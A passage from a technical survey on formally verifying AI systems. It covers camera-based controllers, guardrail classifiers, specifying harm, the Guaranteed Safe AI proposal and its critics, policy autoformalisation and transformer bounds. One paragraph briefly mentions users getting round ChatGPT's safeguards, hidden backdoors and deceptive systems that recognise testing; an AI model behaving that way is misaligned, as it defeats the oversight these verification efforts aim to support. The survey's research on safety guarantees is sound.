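The analysis divided positions within 11 metres of the centreline and heading errors of up to 30 degrees into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier based on zonotopes and branch and bound computed the range of steering angles, which determined the cells that the aircraft could reach next. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and the aircraft probably does leave the runway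 from these states. For heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays in that region indefinitely.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) made this analysis more precise in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The original method lost the link between state and action within each cell. They kept that link and analysed two steps at a time, which reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240. The computation took a total of 3,955 hours across several machines, compared with 51 hours for one step at a time.

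Another case study is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car's camera produces 32 × 32 images, the generator has four latent variables, and the grid has 10,000 cells covering distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even those in which the car is almost stationary and 60 metres away. Such a car moves much less than the width of a cell in one step of 0.05 seconds, but the analysis rounds its new position outwards to whole cells. In the computed set, the car can therefore move a whole cell closer at every step until it hits the other vehicle. Analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

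In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell for the same generator in 1,043 GPU-hours. They proved 6,536 cells safe, more than half of them by working backwards from a collision, and found collisions from the other 3,464. No controller could have avoided most of these collisions, because under the benchmark's equations even full braking cannot stop the car in time from almost a third of the starting states.

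All these proofs cover every starting state in the proved region and every choice of latent values at every step, but only for the loop that contains the generator. They carry over to the real vehicle if the model of its movement is right and if, for every state $s$ and condition $e$ that it meets,

$$\pi(h(s,e)) \in \{\pi(g(s,z)) : z \in Z\},$$

where $Z$ is the set of latent values. The real image need not match a generated one pixel for pixel, as long as the controller would take the same action on both. Nobody has proved that this condition holds for a real camera, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

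### Bounding the perception error

Another approach leaves images out of the proof. It uses a perception contract, a map $M$ that assigns each state $s$ a set of estimates $M(s)$. An analyser proves that the loop is safe as long as every estimate lies in $M(s)$. If the real camera and network always produce estimates in $M(s)$, the real loop is safe too, again provided that the model of its movement is right. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract has to over-approximate the real perception over at least part of the relevant range of environments.

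The vehicle that halved its distance from a target at every step shows how large $M(s)$ can be. If the vehicle acts on an estimate $x + e$ instead of its true position $x$, its next position is

$$x' = x - \frac{x+e}{2} = \frac{x-e}{2}.$$

A vehicle that starts in $[-1,1]$ never leaves it if $|e| \le 1$, so the controller can tolerate errors as large as the distance from the target to the edge. If the vehicle must also never move further from the target, the error must satisfy $|e| \le |x|$, a limit that shrinks to zero at the target.

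Hsieh and colleagues worked on this problem with a simulated lane-keeping car. They divided its states into cells, fitted the centre of $M$ in each cell to sample data, and then made $M$ as large as the safety requirement allowed. They used a program checker to confirm that the car's control code, combined with $M$, met the requirement. They then used sampling to test whether the real estimates stay inside $M$. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates were inside $M$ in several cells. The match was poor near the centre of the lane, because the requirement was that the car's tracking error never increase. They consider this less of a problem, since the car is already where it should be. They also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities of safety, because the test images may not reflect how often each situation occurs on the road.

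*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes a fixed limit on the error in the state estimate and computes which starting states are safe under the worst errors within that limit. A large enough limit covers any error, but the method can then prove fewer states safe. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead learns a map from each estimate to an error bound, which the controller can allow for while it runs.

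*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities instead of a fixed set. It replaces the camera and the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each state, based on 11,108 test images. The analysis gives a probability of failure for the whole loop, assuming the test images are representative.

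A single table also treats the lighting as if it changed at random at every step. Suppose that one image in ten is dark, and the network misreads all the dark images and no others. With a single table, the calculated chance of five misreadings in a row is one in 100,000, but after sunset the network misreads every image. Persistent errors like these are the ones that push the aircraft sideways. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

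### Fog, and a truck on the runway

If fog covers the runway and the generator has learned only from images taken in clear weather, a proof that relies on the generator places no limit on how the aircraft steers. A perception contract restricts the estimates instead of the images, so its proof still holds if the estimates in fog lie in $M(s)$, even if the data included no fog. But someone has to check that they do, and can't do so with images from clear days.

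Neither method can prove that the aircraft won't hit a truck parked on the runway. The state contains only the aircraft's position and heading, and the specification forbids only leaving the runway, so the aircraft could satisfy either kind of certificate while driving into the truck. Ruling this out requires a larger model of the world and a different specification.

Published proofs cover few conditions. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator of colour images for the braking problem. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so it is easy to see which conditions the proof covers. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions starting from another 3,498, but had not yet analysed most of the rest. The benchmark's attention-based perception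 network was too slow to verify, so they replaced it with a convolutional one whose average error in distance was more than twice as large.

Work on contracts can at least reveal dangerous conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Its method identifies the conditions under which each is safe, and can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun.

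### Measuring what the generator covers

Developers can measure what a generator covers before they rely on it, but measuring against the training images cannot reveal that fog is missing from them. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce to each training image. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. Measuring recall exposed a fault in an alternative generator, which had lost large parts of the centreline's dashes. For the generator they used, even the worst match showed only a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

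Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on other images, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The taxiing generator scored 0.849. The greyscale braking generator, for which they had settled every cell, scored only 0.449. It reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost its structure, so the most complete proof is about a generator that imitates the camera poorly. Their own generators scored 0.713 for greyscale and 0.823 for colour, though the comparison somewhat favours the colour generator because it was given the true height of the sun for each image. These scores are averages over simulated images, whereas the proof carries over to the vehicle only if the generator covers every image the vehicle's camera takes.

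In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether a model of perception still holds in a new environment. They write that nobody had investigated earlier contracts and abstractions under such a change. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, and they estimate its ranges of error probabilities from data. They then collect data in the new environment and compute how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within those ranges.

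In a synthetic navigation task, this confidence was between 65% and 78% in four unchanged environments and 0% in ten where a constant error was added to the position estimates. However, these errors were large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% in the mildest case and 2.5% in the worst, and the experiment left out smaller errors that were hard to classify. The confidence is a median over all states, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them. The test used 1,000 runs in each changed environment. Developers could run it for conditions they expect, such as fog, but they cannot collect runs with an obstacle nobody has thought of.

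## Stating what counts as harm

The taxiing aircraft could hit a parked truck without violating its specification, which only forbade leaving the runway. A specification consists of an input region and a set of forbidden outcomes. Somebody has to define both precisely enough for a computer to use, which is much easier for some harms than for others.

### States, meanings and effects

The easiest harms to define are states or actions that a computer can recognise directly. A near mid-air collision between aircraft is one example. If $d$ and $h$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, the forbidden set is

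$$B = \{\, d < 500 \text{ and } h < 100 \,\}.$$

A rule for an office agent can be almost as exact. Suppose the agent must never attach a file from a confidential list to an email outside the company. A program can check this from the list and the recipient's address. But the agent could obey the rule and still type the file's contents into the message, or summarise them in French. To forbid that, the rule would have to cover every text that reveals what the file contains.

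Nobody has a formula for what a text means. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks, as some proposed laws would require. Users might write "Are you a Robot?", "Am i texting to a real human?" or any of a practically endless number of variants. People can usually recognise such a question but can't list every version, so developers train a classifier on examples and let it decide which texts count. A proof that relies on the classifier can be wrong wherever the classifier is wrong. If the classifier misses threats written in slang, a system that has been proved never to send threats can still send those.

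Other harms depend on what happens after the system acts. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks, "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The answer "yes" might leave one user unharmed and put another in hospital, depending on the drug, the dose, the user's health and whether the user believes the answer. The text is the same in both cases, so no rule about text alone can distinguish them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a verifier without a world model can only check how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to.

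The same paper considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Stating this rule exactly would require a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Even people who knew exactly what a piece of advice would lead to might disagree about whether it harmed anyone.

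Designers often replace an effect with something easier to measure. For example, they might require a chatbot to include advice to ask a pharmacist in every answer about medicines. In ordinary use, answers with this advice are probably safer, but the chatbot could recommend a lethal dose and still include it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A stricter rule could make the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines, which would prevent bad advice but also withhold a warning from someone about to mix painkillers and wine.

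Harm can be easier to define for a whole system than for one of its parts. Recognising a pedestrian correctly has no formal definition, but a formula can require that a car never come within a metre of one. The runway proofs likewise specify where the aircraft may go, not what a picture of a runway looks like. A chatbot has no comparable physical boundary that could be used to define harm.

### Regions and sentences

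Input regions are also harder to define for language than for images. Every point in a small box around an image is itself an image that looks much like the original. A language model converts each word or sentence into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and a verifier can draw a region around that vector. But only some vectors correspond to a sentence, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as replacing "safe" with "unsafe" does to the answer about the painkillers.

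Suppose a developer draws a ball around the vector for "safe", with a radius smaller than the distance to the nearest other word. The ball contains infinitely many vectors but only one word, so a proof for it covers a single sentence, which the developer could have checked by running the network once. A larger ball contains more words, but "unsafe" may be among them, because words that appear in similar contexts often have similar vectors. A good network should then give different answers within the ball, so it fails the robustness property.

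Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences of the same class. They got better results by changing a sentence's characters, words or whole phrasing to generate variants, then drawing a box around the resulting vectors and rotating it to fit them closely. The smallest convex shape around the vectors would fit better, but it takes too long to compute in so many dimensions. Networks were easier to verify on these boxes than on balls, and the boxes contained more unseen sentences. Both the size and the shape of the boxes contributed to the improvement. Training the networks on the worst points in each box helped further.

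A well-shaped box can still contain the wrong sentences. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a question about identity, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about identity. If that sentence's vector lies in the box, proving that the network treats every point in the box as a question about identity also proves that it gets this sentence wrong. Developers can't catch such errors by reading the sentences in the box, because there is no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence.

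### Boxes around toxic text

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the idea to guardrail classifiers, which read the text going into or out of a language model and block it if it looks harmful. They trained three of these classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each condenses a text into a vector of activations $x$, and its final layer turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1:

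$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A classifier blocks any text that scores above a threshold $\tau$. To define toxicity, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a rotated box around the resulting vectors. The specification requires every point in the box to score above $\tau$.

If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in the rotated axes, and the weights $w_i$ refer to the same axes, the lowest value of $z$ in the box is

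$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

This is the interval rule for a weighted sum, and it is exact here because each coordinate appears only once. Since $\sigma$ always rises with $z$, the lowest score in the box is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, so the verifier has to evaluate only one corner.

Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each classifier and then several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts, with two thresholds. Every test failed because some point in the specified region scored too low.

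Such a point may not correspond to any text. Suppose a classifier has two activations and computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, and two toxic texts produce the points $(1,0)$ and $(3,3)$. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. But the upright box around them has a corner at $(1,3)$, where $z = -1$ and the score is 0.27, so the box fails even if no text produces that corner. Rotating the box reduces the empty space but usually leaves some.

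The classifiers had also missed real texts. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every classifier's threshold, the lowest of which was 0.13. The single box contains all 10,000 vectors, so one missed text is enough to make it fail. Running the classifier on the texts would have given the same result. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret because clustering can leave out unusual texts, so a failure might come from either a missed text or a corner of the box that contains no real texts.

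Even a successful proof would have covered little of what people mean by toxicity. Kezins and colleagues drew the boxes around 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on another 100 they had held back. Llama's single box contained only 23% of those 100. GPT-2's contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless texts.

Llama's low figure is less surprising given that its vectors have 4,096 coordinates. A new text falls outside the box if even one coordinate is higher or lower than in all 9,900 earlier texts, and the chance of this is 2 in 9,901 for any one coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, about 56% of new texts would fall outside, compared with the 77% that did.

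The proof also covers only the final layer, so it doesn't show which texts lead to vectors in the box. That depends on the billions of weights in the earlier layers. This gap resembles the one between generated and real camera images. Harms other than toxicity, such as help with weapons or self-harm, have no box.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution made of one or more Gaussians fitted to the toxic vectors. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, $z$ has a normal distribution with mean $w\cdot\mu + b$ and variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A standard formula then gives the share of the Gaussian that scores above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. The table compares this share with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts, which are calculated from the classifiers' published accuracy figures. The balanced threshold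 is chosen to balance missed toxic texts against blocked harmless ones, and the cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts.

| Classifier and threshold | Certified coverage | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, cautious (0.13) | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, cautious (0.15) | 98% | 100 | 83 |
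| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 80% | 100 | 3 |

Coverage is a poor guide to how well these classifiers work. Llama made by far the fewest mistakes on the test texts but has lower coverage than GPT-2. BERT reaches 100% coverage only with a threshold that blocks most harmless texts. Coverage describes the fitted clouds, and real toxic texts may differ from these by any amount. For Llama, the fit leaves out correlations between coordinates because 10,000 texts were too few to estimate them. The coverage figures are therefore neither sound bounds on the chance of missing a toxic text nor statistical bounds in the earlier sense.

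### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail study tried to capture a meaning. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues have a larger aim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is to guarantee limits on what AI systems do to the world. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants. Their developers should have to show that they are safe, as the makers of aircraft do.
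2. Testing cannot provide enough assurance for such systems.
3. A guarantee against harm must concern outcomes, so it needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
4. People can write a specification of acceptable outcomes in terms of that model, including how much risk society will accept.
5. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification, or compute a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

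For the second premise, the paper gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safety measures users got around within a day of its release despite months of evaluation. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested. As an analogy, the paper notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

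The fifth premise depends heavily on AI. Proofs about software have needed a lot of expert labour, but AI systems could do much of it. Nobody would have to trust those systems, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm a proof however it was found.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. It considers learning specifications from human behaviour, but notes that even unlimited data often fits many different sets of preferences. It argues that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to this one. That is partly true, but a rough training objective can still produce a useful system, whereas a guarantee offers no protection against a harm its specification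 leaves out.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger version of the case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They reason that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, so society should build its computers and other critical machines to reject anything without a proof of safety. Some of their examples are modest, such as machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. The forbidden outcomes in these examples are states and actions, which are the easiest harms to define.

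### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the world. Dickson argues that the gravest threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely or measure in enough detail to start a simulation. Dickson also notes that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, despite the money and lives at stake. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time examining the threats directly.

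Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly replies that the model must be sound but need not be precise. For example, a model that only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself. The 2024 paper suggests modelling people the same way, by allowing for a set of possible behaviours. It adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

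This reply is correct but leaves the problem of precision. A model that allows a chatbot's users to do anything with its answers is sound. But somebody could use a train timetable to reach a victim, so the computed outcomes include harm even when the chatbot only gives train times. Almost every useful answer would cause an alarm. To remove the alarms, the model has to exclude some human behaviour, and someone has to justify each exclusion. In the discussion of Ammann's post, one critic called the claim that such models can be both sound and informative "risible", and another asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The disagreement about world models is essentially over whether they can be both sound and informative, and no working example has settled it.

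The 2024 paper also argues that good enough models must be possible, because an AI could only threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. However, a model good enough for an attacker to succeed with one plan may not cover every way the system could cause harm, as a verifier's model must.

The paper also allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 99% after ten steps but only 37% after a thousand. Someone has to establish the error rate, which may be as hard as checking the model.

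Another dispute is about how much the advocates promise. Dickson takes them to expect failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper's specifications may include probabilities of harm. The paper's definition supports this reading, since it allows an upper bound on the probability of failure. But calculating that bound requires a sound model of the world, so the first objection still applies.

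Changing the specification can make a problem manageable, as in DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want synthesis machines to prove that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, denied that they had meant this. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and a gatekeeper would check each order against it. The specification would then forbid an action, printing an unlisted sequence, instead of an effect on the human body. A proof that the machine follows the list is much more plausible, but it would not rule out mistakes by the board, and researchers would have to wait for approval of any new sequence.

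Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a language model with only a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro largely agrees for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The proposal is therefore to leave the model unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The model must supply a proof with every action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. This avoids the need to bound the network, but the gatekeeper still needs a definition of harm.

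### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

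ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

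In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which Ammann now directs, therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One candidate project is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. Verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an American military research programme, even on a helicopter with people on board. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the funding for tools but still had some left for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

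ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. Many forbidden outcomes in that field can also be defined exactly, such as a program reading memory it is not authorised to access. A successful firewall would therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify harm to people. The programme is still working on that problem, and its plans include specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

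### Translating written rules into formal ones

Most organisations already have rules in ordinary language, and language models can translate them into formal ones. But a translation can be grammatical and still wrong. For example, a rule might require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's record. A model might translate it as "whenever the agent opens a record, it verifies the identity at some point afterwards". A checker will accept this formula, and may then prove that it holds for an agent that always opens the record first.

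*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents based on language models and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. It cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid code for 96.1% of the tasks, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time in temporal logic, the usual language for rules about the order of events. Dantas and colleagues found no study that reports fewer than 10% errors of meaning on open-ended tasks.

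GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results probably understate what current models can do. One study in the review offers newer but indirect evidence. GPT-5 translated plans into a form that a checker could use, and the resulting judgements about whether plans met their specifications had an F1 score of 96.3% (F1 is a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms). The study did not verify that the translations had the right meaning.

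*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used newer models and a more realistic document, a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written the policy with the help of GPT-5.2 and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the policy into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. A program then rejected translations with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that had no effect, and a second language model judged whether the translation kept the policy's meaning.

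Mondl and colleagues tested their translated rules, together with some extra rules copied from the earlier researchers' software, on recordings of agents at work. On 300 ordinary runs with the hand-coded rules in force, the new rules would have blocked 167. They take this as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy. That is plausible, but the test only counts blocked runs, so it cannot distinguish a good translation from one that is far too strict. In 86 of the runs, the agent tried to write to a record. The new rules would have blocked 85 of these, and a single rule forbidding all writing would have blocked all 86.

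Measuring a translation's faithfulness directly requires a correct formula to compare it with, and a new policy doesn't have one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could help find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the rule about customer records, a solver could compare two translations and produce a short example in which the agent opens the record before verifying the identity. A person who knows no logic can see that the rule should forbid this. But the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both translations share.

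## Bounds for transformer networks

To prove that a language model obeys a formal rule, a verifier has to bound the output of a transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models. Transformers contain affine operations and ReLUs (or smoother functions of a similar shape), which verifiers can already bound. Transformers also multiply uncertain numbers, turn scores into weights, and divide by uncertain numbers. All of these operations occur in a single pass, which is enough for a classifier to label a text or for a language model to score the candidates for one next token, but writing a whole answer takes many passes.

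### Attention

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network turns each token into a vector. Attention then passes information between tokens. The network multiplies the vector of each token $i$ by three trained matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It uses these to compute a score for each pair of tokens, a weight for each score, and a weighted average of the values:

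$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j s_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $m$ is the number of entries in a query, and the formula for the weights $s_{ij}$ is called softmax. A layer usually has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. The layer adds the result to the token's original vector and passes the sum through a small ReLU-style network, with a normalisation step before or after each part.

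If the text is uncertain, so are the queries, keys, attention weights and values. Attention therefore multiplies uncertain numbers together twice, once to get the scores and again to average the values.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Interval multiplication treats its two factors as independent, so its bounds can be looser than necessary when the factors are related. For example, if $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, then $x \cdot x$ lies in $[0,1]$, but interval multiplication allows $-1$ times $1$ and returns $[-1,1]$. Queries and keys are related in a similar way, because the network computes both from the same text.

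Linear bounds need a different rule. Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying out gives the first of two lower bounds, and the upper limits give the other in the same way:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

There are two upper bounds as well:

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

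The first verifier for transformers (*Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the left-hand bound of each pair. No other linear bound has a smaller average error over the box. But as Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, a proof depends on the error at the input where the network comes closest to failing, which the average error may not predict well.

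For $x \cdot x$ on $[-1,1]$, the left-hand lower bound is $-2x-1$, which falls to $-3$ at $x=1$, and the right-hand lower bound is $2x-1$, which falls to $-3$ at $x=-1$. Both minima are worse than the interval bound of $-1$, but the average of the two bounds is $-1$ everywhere. Any weighted average of two sound lower bounds is also sound, so a verifier can choose a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each product and adjust all the weights by gradient ascent until the proof succeeds.

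Huang and colleagues obtained this family of bounds by mixing the two planes directly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same family by another route. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two lower bounds, the larger of them is

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1) \ge L_1 + \alpha(L_2 - L_1).$$

The last step applies the usual linear lower bound for a ReLU, which gives the weighted average again. Existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes therefore also work for attention. Liu and colleagues tried both DeepPoly's quick rule, which sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, and a gradient search.

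Even the best mixture gives a lower bound of $-1$ for $x \cdot x$, when the true minimum is 0. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error with polynomial zonotopes, which some verifiers also use for controllers. If a noise symbol $e$ stands for $x$, the product is $e^2$, and its range is exactly $[0,1]$. But multiplying two 100-term expressions can give 10,000 terms, so the verifier has to merge the smaller ones into plain error intervals, which loses some precision.

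### Weights that sum to one

Softmax combines exponentials, a sum and a division, which Shi and colleagues bound in stages. The graph of $e^z$ curves upwards, so a tangent lies below it and a line joining its endpoints lies above it. The same is true of $1/y$ for positive $y$. The verifier bounds each exponential, adds these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and then uses the rule for products to multiply each exponential by that reciprocal.

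Every stage is sound, but the bounds on the individual weights no longer guarantee that the weights sum to one. Suppose three tokens all have the value 10, and their weights lie in $[0.5,0.7]$, $[0.2,0.4]$ and $[0,0.2]$. The weighted average is always 10, but if each weight can vary independently, the computed range is $[7,13]$.

Zhang and colleagues restore the missing condition when they bound the average. To find the upper bound, the verifier starts every weight at its lower limit and gives the remainder to the token with the highest value until that token reaches its upper limit, then to the next highest, and so on. With values of 10, 4 and 1, the starting weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The first token takes 0.2 and the second takes 0.1, so the upper bound is

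$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2.$$

The lower bound is 6.4, found by giving the remainder to the lowest values first. Treating the weights as independent would have given $[5.8, 8.8]$. If the values are also uncertain, the verifier uses their upper limits for the upper bound and their lower limits for the lower bound.

### Dividing by an uncertain number

Layer normalisation rescales the $d$ numbers in a token's vector so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1:

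$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The network then multiplies each $z_k$ by a trained constant and adds another.

Layer normalization of only two numbers, $x_1 > x_2$, always gives $1$ and $-1$. If their difference is between 1 and 3, then $x_1 - \mu$ and $\sigma$, which both equal half the difference, lie in $[0.5, 1.5]$. Dividing one interval by the other, without accounting for the fact that the two quantities are equal, gives $[0.33, 3]$, although the true quotient is 1. The bounds get looser as the lower limit of $\sigma$ approaches zero. Networks add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but with a typical constant of 0.00001 the division can still multiply an error by about 316.

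A bound that ignores the division altogether can be tighter. After normalisation the $z_k$ sum to 0 and their squares sum to at most $d$. If one of them equals $t$, the others sum to $-t$, and their squares must add up to at least $t^2/(d-1)$. Therefore

$$t^2 + \frac{t^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |t| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

For two numbers, this gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, uses vectors with 768 entries, so the bound is about 27.7. That is loose for a typical entry, but it holds however much error has built up in earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues use this bound to tighten the ones they get by other means.

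Some experiments change the network to avoid the division in normalisation. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes normalisation an affine operation. The vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition also used a simpler replacement for the usual normalisation.

### What verifiers have certified

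Most of this work concerns classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. The usual specification is that the label stays the same when one word's vector moves by up to a distance $\epsilon$ in any direction and the other words stay fixed.

Back-substitution through attention layers takes a lot of computation because each position depends on every other position. Shi and colleagues therefore carry linear bounds, expressed in terms of the words that vary, forwards through the attention layers and use back-substitution for the other operations. This reduces the computation needed for back-substitution by a factor proportional to the length of the text. In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses a kind of zonotope suited to several measures of distance. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT was notably faster than the best version of the earlier method but did not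 certify more.

The table shows more recent results. The first three rows compare the largest $\epsilon$ that the verifier could certify with the 2020 method's, so they have no percentage of cases certified. The last two rows fix $\epsilon$ and give the percentage of texts that passed.

| Verifier | Network | What may change | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
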